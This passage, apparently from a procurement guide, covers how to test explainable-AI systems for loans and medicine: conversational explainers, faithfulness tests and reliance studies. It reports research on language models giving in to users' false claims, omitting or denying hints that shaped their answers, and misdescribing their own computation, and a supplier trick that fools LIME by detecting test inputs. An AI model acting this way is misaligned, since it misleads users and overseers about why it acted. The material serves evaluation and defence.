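Users nevertheless did well with TalkToModel. Slack and colleagues asked 45 healthcare workers and 13 machine-learning professionals factual questions about a diabetes model. Each participant got five questions to answer with TalkToModel and five with a point-and-click dashboard. The healthcare workers answered 86.2% of the questions with TalkToModel, and 91.8% of those answers were correct. With the dashboard, they answered 74.7%, and 66.1% of those answers were correct. The median time per question was 76.3 seconds with TalkToModel and 158.8 seconds with the dashboard. Nearly half of their mistakes came from two questions about the most important features for one patient.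 To answer these on the dashboard, they had to find the right tab, select the patient and rank the features.

These results show that people could find facts about a model faster by asking for them, but not that anyone made better decisions about patients. Accuracy also depends on who asks and what they ask. When Nguyen and colleagues gave 30 laypeople the original TalkToModel with the same diabetes data, only 59.0% of their answers were correct. Some questions in that study were designed to require follow-ups.

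#### What newer language models changed

TalkToModel needed tens of thousands of artificial training examples for each new dataset. Newer systems use general language models that can already choose a function from a list and fill in the values. The supplier describes each function in words, such as "run the model with one input changed". SimXAI works this way with eleven functions, most of them based on the question types in the question bank. When Nguyen and colleagues used SimXAI to run TalkToModel's unchanged computations, users' accuracy rose to 92.1%.

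SimXAI chose the right function for 86% of single questions and for 92.5% to 96% of questions in longer conversations. These figures aren't directly comparable with TalkToModel's, because they don't count errors in the values given to the function. Running the right function with one missed payment instead of two would have counted as correct. The longer conversations contained only 71 questions, and another language model wrote them.

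Krjutškov, Barbu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability Assistant*, tested four language models on answering questions about a forecast of a building's energy use. A response counted as correct only if it contained the right function calls with the right values. Accuracy ranged from 74% to 94% across the models. Replacing the language model can therefore change how often a system misreads its users, even if the supplier changes nothing else. The contract should require the supplier to repeat the tests whenever it replaces the model.

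Letting a language model word the answers introduces another source of error, because it can misstate a result, which TalkToModel's templates can't do. In SimXAI, between 91.5% and 93.6% of answers were faithful to what the function had returned, so six to nine in every hundred were not, which is a lot for a lender. A supplier can avoid most of this risk by letting the language model choose the computation and using templates to report the figures. Even an explanation that repeats the function's result exactly can be unfaithful to the predictive model if the function approximates that model poorly.

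This design also affects privacy. In Krjutškov and colleagues' system, the computations run on the organisation's own server, but an outside company's language model receives the question and the list of functions. The server may also send the model a summary of the results. A loan officer can easily type an applicant's name into her question, so the bank has to treat the questions as personal data.

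Menus and free questions can use the same functions. The ward's software could have buttons for the six questions in its specification and a text box for any others. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) similarly recommends combining conversation with graphics and evidence that users can inspect.

### One language model for both advice and answers

In some systems, a language model does the whole job, without a separate predictive model. It reads the loan application, recommends refusal, and answers the officer's questions about its recommendation. This design is the cheapest to build and can respond to almost any question. But if the officer asks what a debt ratio of 30 would have changed, the model generates more text rather than applying a formula, so nobody can check the answer by repeating a calculation.

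To answer a "what if" question, the system can change the debt ratio in the file and have the language model assess the application again. This is better than asking the model what it would have advised. Because language models can respond differently to the same input, the system should assess both versions several times. Suppose the model recommends refusal in 19 of 20 runs with the original file and in 6 of 20 with the altered one. The officer then knows that the change makes the system much less likely to recommend refusal, although answering this one question requires 40 runs. The system can't answer "why" questions this way, so it has to rely on the model's self-explanation, which may not report what produced the advice.

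| Design | What the supplier can promise | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed menu | Every listed question leads to the intended computation | No answers to unlisted questions |
| Language model in front of a separate predictive model | Anyone can repeat the computation behind an answer | Some misread questions and, without templates, some misstated results |
| One language model for advice and answers | A reply to almost any question | No independent computation to compare with the reply |

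If a separate model is available, the third design is hard to justify for a decision that an applicant may contest, because the bank would have to defend answers it can't reproduce.

### Finding the wrong answers

#### Misread questions

When a system misreads a question, the mistake is hard to notice because the answer looks normal. Nguyen and colleagues give an example from TalkToModel. A user asked what the model would predict if a patient's glucose were 50, and then "What if it was 105?" The program kept the glucose at 50, set the patient's body mass index to 105, and predicted diabetes. It printed both values, so an attentive user could have caught the mistake. Krjutškov and colleagues go further and make the language model state what it is about to compute.

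Testers can use paraphrases to find questions that the system misreads. They word a question with a known answer in several ways, including slang, typing errors and double negatives, and check whether the system runs the same computation each time. *GLARE* (Vasu and Mangannavar, 2026) did this for a system that answers questions about an image classifier by searching a database of explanations. Paraphrases produced the same result as the original in 94.1% of 791 tests.

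A system can be consistent and still wrong if it misreads every version of a question in the same way. In the same tests, a simple pattern matcher was slightly more consistent than GLARE, at 95.0%, but answered only 74.4% of ordinary questions correctly, compared with GLARE's 95.2%. The paraphrases were also mild. When Vasu and Mangannavar tried 34 informally worded questions, GLARE produced a working database query for all of them, but only 12% of the results were right. It failed all seven questions with double negatives.

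For some questions it hadn't been trained to handle, GLARE ran the closest query available. Vasu and Mangannavar call this graceful degradation because the system doesn't crash, but a loan officer would be better off with an error message. The unanswerable questions in the ward's test would expose this fault.

#### Contradictions between turns

Suppose the system first tells the officer that missed payments were the main reason for the refusal, then ten minutes later says the main reason was debt. It may have switched to a different reference person or kept a value from an earlier "what if" question. Each answer may be defensible on its own, so a tester who checks one answer at a time will miss the problem.

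A better test uses whole conversations. The tester asks the same question at the beginning and again after several others. She also asks questions whose answers constrain each other. For example, in the loan model, a lower debt ratio always means lower risk, so if the system reports an approval at a ratio of 30, it must also report one at 25. If an answer changes because someone corrected the applicant's record, the system should point that out.

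#### Agreement with the user

An officer who suspects that the applicant's short time in the job was decisive may ask, "It was mainly her job, wasn't it?" Language models tend to agree with such suggestions. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), models changed their answers in 4% to 11% of cases when the user asked "Are you sure?" and in 15% to 34% when the user made a false claim. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) found higher rates in five models that process images as well as text. They gave in to pressure from a plain statement about 58% of the time in a single exchange and 52% over several turns.

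When a separate model makes the prediction, the officer's opinion can't change the computed contributions, but it can affect how the language model describes them. Testers should repeat their questions with a wrong suggestion attached and compare the answers. They should also attach true corrections, because a system that never changes its answer would pass a test that used only wrong suggestions. If the officer points out that the bank mistakenly recorded a payment as missed, the system should offer to rerun the model. *FIGS* (2026) describes a benchmark, SycoBench-600, that measures both how often models give in and how selectively they accept corrections. It also points out that earlier research didn't distinguish acknowledging a user's concern from endorsing an unsupported claim. The system can acknowledge the officer's doubts about the applicant's job without agreeing that the job was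 the main reason.

#### Invented policies and sources

The officer might ask whether the bank makes exceptions for applicants with a guarantor. A language model may reply that the bank does and cite a nonexistent section of the lending manual, as ChatGPT gave the American lawyers made-up precedents.

Software can catch much of this. The system should quote a policy only from a stored document, and a separate program should confirm that the quoted words appear there. The same program can check that every figure in an answer appears in the computation's result. It won't catch an answer that says the risk would fall *by* 50% when it would fall *to* 50%, so people still have to read a sample. Testers should also ask the system about invented policies and count how often it describes them as if they existed.

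#### Slow answers

A twenty-second wait for an answer is acceptable when deciding on a loan but not on a ward round. Users of SimXAI rated its response time at 4.03 out of 5, compared with 4.37 for the original TalkToModel, which used smaller language models, though the difference could be due to chance. The explanation method can also cause delay, since computing Shapley values may require many runs of the model being explained.

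The buyer should measure the time from sending a question to seeing the complete answer at the busiest hour. The time limit should apply to the slowest one in twenty answers, because an average can hide delays that make a doctor give up. The system can prepare the reasons for each patient's position before anyone asks, and should report that it has no answer yet if the time runs out.

#### Replaying the log

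Every few months, a tester should rerun the computations from a sample of stored exchanges. For this, the log has to contain more than the ward's specification requires: the system's interpretation of the question, the function and its values, the raw result, and the versions of both the language model and the predictive model. The new result should match the stored one exactly. If it doesn't, the supplier may have changed the model without recording the change, or the log may be incomplete. The tester then compares the stored result with the text the officer saw to find errors in wording.

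Replay may not reproduce the language model's sentences, because the model may word the same result differently or its supplier may have withdrawn that version. The bank therefore has to keep the original text. If one language model gave both the advice and the answers, the tester can only ask it again, and a different reply wouldn't show whether the first or second was wrong.

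## Testing whether an explanation is faithful

Replaying a log can confirm that the system reported the result of its computation correctly, but not that the reasons it gave led to the advice, because nobody has a list of a complex model's true reasons to check them against. People can't supply the list either. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that anyone who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation of it wouldn't need the explanation.

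If a bank asks experienced loan officers to rate the statement "refused because of two missed payments", they may rate it highly because they would have refused the applicant for that reason. Their ratings measure how plausible the statement is, rather than whether the model used that reason. Comparing the statement with reasons written by experts has the same problem. It also penalises faithful explanations of the model's mistakes, which should look wrong.

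Explanations can improve users' decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights the words it supposedly relied on. It highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and make fewer mistakes, although the highlights had nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. A buyer therefore needs one test for whether explanations are faithful and another for how they affect decisions.

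Jacovi and Goldberg also advise against judging explanations as simply faithful or unfaithful. Any explanation shorter than the model leaves something out, so someone who looks hard enough can always find a case where the two differ. They prefer to measure how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or kind of input. A bank could measure how often its explanations fail, both overall and for groups such as self-employed applicants. Readable models need testing too, because a supplier may claim that a model explains itself without having checked. Testing the loan formula only requires comparing the sum on the screen with the sum that decided the case.

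### Methods that explain predictive models

#### Scrambling the model

In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed testing a model's explanations by destroying what the model has learned and checking whether the explanations change. They took a network that recognises objects in photographs and replaced its learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting nearest the output. A heat map of what the network relied on should then change too. Maps from some methods did, but those from two popular methods, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, hardly changed when the upper layers became random. These maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes in a picture without using the network.

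A tester could do the same to the loan model by scrambling its coefficients. If the bar chart still ranks missed payments first for one applicant after another, the chart doesn't depend on the model.

This check catches only explanations that ignore the model. A chart with every bar pointing the wrong way would still pass, because it would change with the coefficients. Failing the check isn't conclusive either. Gal Yona and Daniel Greenfeld argued in 2021 that Adebayo and colleagues' choice of tasks had confounded their results, and that the results therefore didn't show that the failed methods were useless.

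#### Removing the inputs said to matter

A bar chart of inputs is meant to show which ones mattered most to the output. A tester can check it by removing the top inputs and measuring how much the output changes. She can also keep only those inputs and see whether the output stays the same.

Removing part of an image can change a network's output just because the altered picture is strange. A photograph with a grey square over the dog, for example, is unlike anything the network learned from. In 2019, Sara Hooker and colleagues addressed this by removing the pixels that each explanation method ranked highest from the training images, then retraining the network. If those pixels had carried the important information, accuracy should have fallen sharply. For many popular methods, the rankings were no better than random ones.

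But the retrained network is a different model, and it may have learned to use pixels that the original ignored. Hooker's test is therefore better at showing which pixels carry information than which ones the original network used. The problem is smaller for a loan application, because the tester can replace a debt ratio of 45 with another ordinary value and run the same model again.

#### Comparing methods on the same case

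A buyer who wants to avoid these tests might run several explanation methods and trust them where they agree. In 2022, Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues studied how much such methods agree, after data scientists told them in interviews that the methods often contradicted each other. They applied six methods to models trained on four datasets, including German credit applications and COMPAS records. One measure was the share of top-ranked features that two methods had in common. If one method ranks missed payments and debt as the top two reasons and another ranks missed payments and time in the job, the share is one half.

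The explanation methods often disagreed. In an online study, data scientists who had to choose between conflicting explanations often relied on rules of thumb, such as picking the one that best matched their intuition. Choosing this way favors plausible explanations, whether or not they are faithful.

Disagreement between two explanation methods doesn't prove that either explanation is false, since changing the reference person can change the main reason for the same refusal. Agreement is also weak evidence of faithfulness, because both methods may rely on the same false assumption about the model. Comparing them is still an easy way to find cases that need a closer look.

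#### What an attribution can't reveal

Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved in 2024 that better software can't fix some failures of Shapley values and some other attribution methods. Their theorem covers methods that divide the whole difference between a model's output and a reference output among the inputs, and whose scores can be summed across models.

In an invented example, two models estimate risk from the debt ratio alone. Both give 20% at the reference ratio of 20 and 60% at the applicant's ratio of 45. Because the debt ratio is the only input, its share must be the full 40-point difference in both models. In the first model, risk rises steadily by 1.6 points for each point of debt ratio, so lowering the ratio to 44 reduces the risk to 58.4%. In the second, risk peaks at a ratio of 40 and then declines, so lowering the ratio to 44 raises the risk to 61%. An applicant therefore can't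 tell from the 40-point share whether paying off a little debt would help.

The theorem generalises this to any class of models flexible enough to bend in such ways, including neural networks. Attributions with these properties are sometimes no better than guessing at questions such as whether a small change would raise or lower the output. The loan formula doesn't have this problem, because it is simple enough that a lower debt ratio always means a lower risk. For specific questions, Bilodeau and colleagues offer a practical alternative, which is to run the model repeatedly with changed inputs. This can give better answers than many elaborate attribution methods.

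#### Arranging an innocent explanation

All these tests assume that the supplier is honest. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues showed how a dishonest supplier could make LIME and software that estimates Shapley values give misleading explanations. Both methods rely on altered copies of a case, which often don't look like real people. Slack and colleagues built a system that detected these copies and applied a harmless rule to them, while applying a discriminatory rule to real cases. In a test on COMPAS records, the discriminatory rule used only race, but LIME's explanations ranked irrelevant features that the researchers had invented as most important.

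A supplier can mislead without such a trick. Sebastian Bordt and colleagues argued in 2022 that explanations of this kind are unsuitable when the provider and the recipient have opposing interests. The provider can choose the method, its settings and the reference person, and each choice may be defensible. A bank that doesn't want to discuss its payment records could choose the reference person that makes debt the main reason, and the applicant couldn't tell that it had done so.

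The buyer can make both kinds of manipulation harder by specifying the method, settings and reference in the contract. Testers should also choose the cases themselves and run them through the program that makes the real decisions. A real past application with one ordinary change is much harder for a supplier to recognise as a test than one of the artificial copies LIME generates.

### What language models leave out

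Self-explanations need different tests because the same language model produces both the advice and the explanation. In the most common test, researchers add something to the input that changes the model's answer, then check whether the explanation mentions it.

Miles Turpin and colleagues used this design in 2023 with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one version, the prompt contained worked multiple-choice examples in which the correct answer always came first. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the models followed this pattern on new questions, but generally rationalised their choices instead of mentioning it. Accuracy fell by up to 36 percentage points across the biases Turpin and colleagues tried.

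In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Brauner and colleagues (2023) cut short the reasoning that models write before they answer, or inserted a mistake into it, and then let the model finish. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't need the written steps to reach it. The results varied widely from task to task, and more capable models often depended less on their written reasoning. This may be because a capable model can answer an easy question without the steps, but in that case the steps aren't the reason for its answer.

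#### Hints in reasoning models

In 2025 Anthropic researchers tested *reasoning models*, which developers train to produce long chains of reasoning before answering. They added a hint to exam questions, such as a suggested answer, and looked at the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length and detail do not show that an explanation is faithful. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) reports that some reasoning models denied seeing a hint that they had demonstrably used.

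Young repeated the experiment with twelve models whose weights are public, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Individual models acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases. Training method and model family predicted this rate better than size did, so a buyer can't assume that a larger model will explain itself more faithfully.

These figures depend on how researchers count an acknowledgement. In related work, Young applied three ways of counting to the same 10,276 cases and got overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A supplier that says its model discloses 90% of influences should therefore also publish its scoring rules.

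The user may see even less than the researchers did, because many systems show a short answer and hide the longer reasoning. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which models had followed a misleading hint, and searched both the answer and the reasoning for words related to the hint.

| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Hidden reasoning only | 55.4% |
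| Both texts | about 32% |
| Neither text | 11.8% |
| Visible answer only | 0.5% |

A loan officer who read only the answer would have found no trace of the hint in about two thirds of these cases. If the supplier makes the hidden reasoning available, the bank should keep it for investigators. That reasoning will still omit some influences, and it can contain a word related to the hint without disclosing that the model relied on the hint.

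*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) disputes the conclusion that such reasoning is unfaithful, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without putting the hint into words. This argument has some merit, because an explanation can be incomplete without containing anything false. But if the file includes the remark "the branch manager expects a refusal" and that remark changes the advice, an explanation that lists only the applicant's debts misleads the officer, even if the list is accurate.

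#### Describing a calculation

Some self-explanations omit influences and also misdescribe the method the model used. In 2025 Anthropic traced the internal steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of steps estimated the sum, while another computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Combining the two gave 95. But when researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens.

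The answer and the arithmetic in the explanation were both correct, so nobody could have detected the error by reading the explanation. A language model that assesses loans could similarly cite the bank's lending policy as its reason after reaching its recommendation in some other way.

### Whether a model can report on itself

A model might give better explanations if it had some access to its own internal states. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested for such access by planting known states in models. In one trial, Lindsey recorded the internal pattern that text in capital letters produced in Claude Opus 4.1, added it while the model processed an unrelated prompt, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. The model reported one and connected it with loudness or shouting, before it had written anything from which it could have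 inferred this.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time when Lindsey chose the best layer and strength for the injection. He stresses that failures "remain the norm" and that the models may have invented other details in their reports.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) doubt that such results show introspection, because a model that only detects that something is unusual would also report an injection. They therefore added trials that used the prompt to push the model towards a concept, without directly altering its internal states. Four open models often reported an injection in these trials too, even after being told about the difference. Singh and colleagues couldn't retest Anthropic's model, so they haven't directly refuted Anthropic's result.

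They also re-examined experiments in which models predicted labels computed from their own internal states. Simple classifiers given only the input did as well as the models. The models could therefore have succeeded without access to their internal states, much as a colleague who knows the bank's customers can guess a loan officer's reasons. *Agentic Large Language Models* calls the overall evidence on such access mixed.

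#### Training models to explain themselves

Several groups have tried to train this ability. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) gave the model Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with an added hint. They then trained a copy of it to predict whether removing the hint would change the original model's answer, and what the new answer would be. The copy got both parts right 83.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for a different model given the same training and 8.9% for Qwen3-8B without this training.

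The 25-point gap between the two trained models suggests that a model has some advantage in explaining a copy of itself. A supplier who adopted this method would be using one fixed model to explain another, so it would have to retrain the explainer after updating the original.

In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) found that models trained to detect which inserted phrases had changed their answers still left those phrases out of their explanations. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model whenever it mentioned a phrase that had changed its answer or omitted one that hadn't, so mentioning every phrase would earn no more than mentioning none.

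Cheah and colleagues measured success by the correlation between whether a phrase influenced the model's answer and whether the explanation mentioned it, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. For phrases such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", training raised the correlation from near zero to 0.664 in one model and 0.607 in another. If explanations leave out a phrase that had influence as often as they mention one that had none, a correlation of 0.664 means the explanation is right about the phrase in about 83% of cases.

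Training on one kind of phrase carried over only weakly, if at all, to another kind. The models were small, and the researchers decided which phrases were influential before training, even though training could change the models' answers. The models' explanations became shorter, which avoids false mentions but may leave users with less context.

*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning taught models to report an internal signal correctly without using the signal itself. Altering the signal during training corrected this. A supplier that claims to have trained its model to explain its advice should therefore show that the explanations change when the causes of its advice change, on kinds of cases that weren't in the training data.

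### The case for using such explanations anyway

An explanation that is sometimes wrong may still help someone anticipate what a system will do. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this with 18 language models, including leading ones from late 2025. Each model answered questions such as whether a described patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Five other language models then predicted its answer for a similar patient, first without the explanation and then with it. The measure of success is

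gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictions are right 80% of the time without explanations and 86% with them, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20, or 30% of the possible improvement. Across the 18 models, the average gain ranged from 11% to 37%.

Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a different family of models that had given the same answer. The original explanations were better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, which they take as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. But the substitutes produced roughly nine tenths of the gain, so most of the benefit came from what any capable model could have written about the case.

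Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the next answer wrong after reading them. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car run over four men and steering it into four women. It let the car continue, on the stated principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it steered the car into the men.

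Self-explanations are therefore useful for finding things to check. A developer can read a thousand of them, notice that many mention applicants' postcodes, and test whether postcodes affect the advice. An explanation in a refusal letter needs stronger evidence that it is faithful, because the applicant receives only that one, and explanations being faithful on average doesn't help her if hers is misleading. Mayne and colleagues warn that their measure may not provide enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case.

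Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, asked models for explanations that are easier to check. A model classified a text, such as a film review, and then edited it as little as possible so that its own classification would change. The researchers gave the edited text back to the model to see whether the classification changed. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

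Under one set of instructions, models had to identify the key evidence before editing. Their edits became smaller and closer to what people considered important, but changed the classification less often. A buyer who chose the explanations that looked most sensible would therefore have picked the less faithful ones.

### An acceptance test

A bank can use the same idea without asking the system to propose the edit. A tester picks a reason from the explanation, changes the matching detail in the application, and runs the system again. If the decision stays the same, that reason didn't decide the case by itself.

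The refused applicant has a debt ratio of 45, two missed payments and one year in her job, and the model estimates her risk at 65%. Suppose the reason in her letter is "short time in the job". The tester changes one year to five, the value for the bank's reference person. The log-odds fall from 0.6 to 0.2, a risk of about 55%. The bank would still have refused her, so the letter fails the test. If the reason had been the missed payments, the tester would have removed both, her risk would have dropped to about 27%, and the bank would have approved her.

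The result depends on the replacement value. The bank would have approved the loan if the applicant had spent seven years in the job instead of five. The specification therefore has to set the replacement value for each factor before testing starts, or the supplier could keep changing it until the explanation passes. The tester should use the same reference as the explanation, since time in a job is only "short" compared with someone else's.

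#### Reasons that act together

A reason can pass this test and still only partly explain the refusal. The tester therefore also runs the reverse test, keeping the stated reasons and setting everything else to the reference values. If the bank would still refuse, the stated reasons are enough to account for the decision.

| Reasons in the letter | Risk after changing only them | Risk after changing everything else |
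|---|---|---|
| Time in the job | 55%, refused | 17%, approved |
| Missed payments | 27%, approved | 40%, approved |
| Missed payments and debt ratio | 17%, approved | 55%, refused |

Of the three letters, only the one that names both her missed payments and her debts passes both tests. The missed payments were necessary for the refusal but wouldn't have caused it without the debts.

The first test can reject a truthful explanation when an applicant has more faults than the refusal required. Another applicant has a debt ratio of 85, three missed payments and five years in his job, so his risk is 93%. Lowering the debt ratio to 30 leaves a risk of 60%, and removing the missed payments instead leaves 55%. Neither change alone alters the decision, so a tester would reject a letter that truthfully names both reasons. Making both changes together reduces the risk to 12%. The tester should therefore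 change all the stated reasons at once before calling an explanation false.

A failed test also doesn't show that a factor had no effect. The first applicant's short time in the job still added 0.4 to her log-odds. A letter could truthfully call it a contributing factor, so the letter's wording determines which test applies.

Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since ten inputs form 1,013 groups of two or more. Text is also difficult to test because words can matter through their relationship to each other. In a fact-checking example from Sun (2026), *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, the name "Rodney" in a claim supports the verdict because the same name appears in the evidence. Replacing the name in both places would preserve the match and might lead a tester to conclude wrongly that the name didn't matter, so she should also test replacing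 it in only one place.

#### Testing a language model's reasons

The same test works when one language model gives both the advice and the reasons, but the tester has to run each version of the application several times. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests of faithfulness don't suit self-explanations, partly because the same input can produce different outputs. Repeated runs partly address this variation. If the model recommends refusal in 12 of 20 runs with the original application and 8 of 20 with the altered one, the difference could easily be due to chance, and the tester needs more runs before drawing a conclusion.

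The tester has to change a fact everywhere it appears. If the form gives a new debt ratio but an attached bank letter still states the old one, the model may respond to the contradiction.

She should also change facts that the explanation doesn't mention, such as the applicant's name, age or neighbourhood, and add remarks such as the branch manager's opinion. If the advice changes, the explanation left out something that mattered. This test could have revealed the omission in the benefits agency's letter to Oliver, which didn't mention his neighbourhood. Testing only the stated reasons would give a supplier an incentive to name one safe factor and omit the embarrassing ones.

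A company could offer the results as evidence that it meets EASA's objective that explanations be valid. The agency suggests no method of its own for this objective.

#### How many cases to test

A supplier may report that it tested 300 explanations and found no failures. This doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

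p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

The bank can therefore be 95% confident only that the failure rate is no more than about 1%. If it sends 20,000 refusal letters a year, up to 200 of them could still give a false reason. When no test fails, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests, so a bank that wants to rule out a rate above 0.1% needs about 3,000 tests without a failure. One failure in 300 tests raises the upper limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

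The calculation assumes that the tester drew the cases at random from those the system will handle. Three hundred variations on ten applications aren't 300 independent tests. The sample also needs enough cases from each small group. If only 30 of the 300 applicants were self-employed, their failure rate could still be nearly 10% even if the test found no failures.

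## Testing whether explanations improve decisions

A loan officer can get a faithful explanation and still make the same mistakes. To find out whether explanations help, the bank has to compare decisions made with and without them. Most experiments have studied the simplest case, in which the explanation appears once beside the advice and the user can't ask questions about it.

### Setting up the comparison

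Suppose the bank tests its system on past loan applications and assigns its officers at random to three groups. One group decides from the file alone, a second also sees the system's advice, and the third sees the file, the advice and its explanation. Comparing the two groups that see the advice shows what the explanation adds. Without the advice-only group, the bank would credit the explanation with the effect of the advice.

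Comparing officers who receive advice with the officers who decide alone shows how much harm wrong advice does. Officers with advice might make mistakes in 15 of 20 cases where the advice is wrong, but if unaided officers get 12 of the same cases wrong, the advice added only three mistakes.

The bank should also compare each group with the system working alone. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reviewed earlier studies in which people given explained advice did better than people without help. In each study, the system alone would have done better still. For example, people predicting others' income category were right 65% of the time alone and 73% with the system, while the system alone was right 75% of the time.

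The participants should be people who will use the system, including new staff. Some of the advice they see must be wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a pilot that included only cases with correct advice. That design can't detect over-reliance, because agreeing with the system is always right. The test cases should use errors the system has really made, since errors that a tester invents may be easier to spot.

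The bank also needs to know the right answer in each case, but repayment records can't show this for applicants it refused. It could use cases whose answer doesn't depend on later repayment, such as applications that break a lending rule, or ask a panel of experts to judge each case without seeing the advice.

If there are too few officers for separate groups, each officer can work under every condition, but on different applications. A study of 86 intensive-care doctors, *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, rotated patients between conditions. It is riskier to show one person the same case first without advice, then with advice, and then with an explanation, because she may improve just by looking again.

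Another group can get the advice with a deliberately faulty explanation. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes such a check. Researchers shuffled the reasons for recommended insulin doses among the patient's features without telling the doctors. If faulty explanations change decisions as much as real ones do, users are responding to the presence of an explanation rather than its content.

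### Why accuracy alone hides harm

Suppose officers decide 100 yes-or-no cases, and the system's advice is right in 80 of them.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 76 of 80 (95%) | 79 of 80 (99%) |
| Wrong advice rejected | 5 of 20 (25%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| Wrong advice followed (over-reliance) | 15 of 20 (75%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Correct decisions | 81 of 100 | 81 of 100 |

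A bank that measured only accuracy would conclude that the explanations made no difference. In fact, they made officers follow the system more often whether it was right or wrong, and the benefit happened to equal the harm. For yes-or-no decisions,

accuracy = a × F + (1 − a) × R

where a is the share of advice that is right, F is how often users follow right advice, and R is how often they reject wrong advice. If a recession reduced the system's accuracy to 60% and the officers kept the same habits, they would make 67 correct decisions in 100 without explanations and 63 with them. If the system improved to 90%, they would make 88 without explanations and 90 with them. Explanations that only make people more compliant therefore look better the more accurate the system is, and worst when the bank most needs its officers to catch errors.

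With the formula, the bank can include more wrong advice in the test than officers see at work, measure F and R separately, and then calculate accuracy using the real value of a. This assumes officers behave the same way when errors are rarer, but they may not.

When there are more than two possible answers, a person who catches the system's error must still find the right answer. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes two hypothetical people, Avery and Blake, who sort images into 1,000 categories with a system that is right 10% of the time. Both can always tell whether the system is right, and they answer for themselves when it is wrong. Alone, Avery is right 80% of the time and Blake 50%, so with the system they reach 82% and 55%. They rely on the system equally well, but Blake still gets 45% of the images wrong.

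Fok and Weld also object to judging reliance by outcomes. Suppose a system recommends approving two loan applicants with identical files, and one repays but the other defaults. By the usual definition, following the advice was appropriate for the first and inappropriate for the second, although no officer could have told them apart. Fok and Weld would instead call reliance appropriate if the user follows either her own judgement or the system's, whichever is more likely to be right given what she knows. That is a fairer way to judge an individual officer, but the outcome-based rates are still useful over many cases, because luck affects all the groups alike.

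The test also needs enough cases in which the advice is wrong. With only 20 such cases, the difference between rejecting five and rejecting two could easily be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the rejection rate from 25% to 10% at the usual significance level, the bank needs about 100 decisions on wrong advice in each group. To detect a fall from 40% to 35%, it needs about 1,500 in each. Both figures apply only if the decisions are independent, so the bank needs more decisions if each officer handles many cases.

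A satisfaction survey cannot replace these measurements. The intensive-care doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were did not correlate with whether the explanations influenced their prescriptions.

### More agreement, but little better judgement

Bansal and colleagues ran one of the largest experiments with suitable comparison groups. They recruited 1,626 online workers, many of whom failed the screening, and had about 100 for each condition. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The researchers chose cases on which the system was about as accurate as people, 84% for the reviews and 65% for the logic questions. For the reviews, they paid a bonus for exceeding 90% accuracy, so nobody could earn it by always following the system.

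Some participants worked alone, some saw the advice with the system's confidence, and others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words or sentences that supported the advice, and for the logic questions it was a short written argument.

Advice with a confidence figure helped on all three tasks. On beer reviews, accuracy rose from 82% to 89%, better than either people or the system alone. Adding explanations produced no significant further improvement, and accuracy with the standard highlights was 88%. Highlights written by a person didn't produce a significant improvement either, so the quality of the software's explanations probably wasn't the main problem.

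Although the totals didn't change, explanations made participants more accurate when the system was right. When it was wrong, explanations made them less accurate on beer reviews and logic questions. They did about 5% better on book reviews, perhaps because the system's mistakes there were obvious to most people. Bansal and colleagues also tried highlighting evidence for both answers whenever the system was unsure. This made participants less inclined to agree with uncertain advice, but didn't significantly improve their accuracy.

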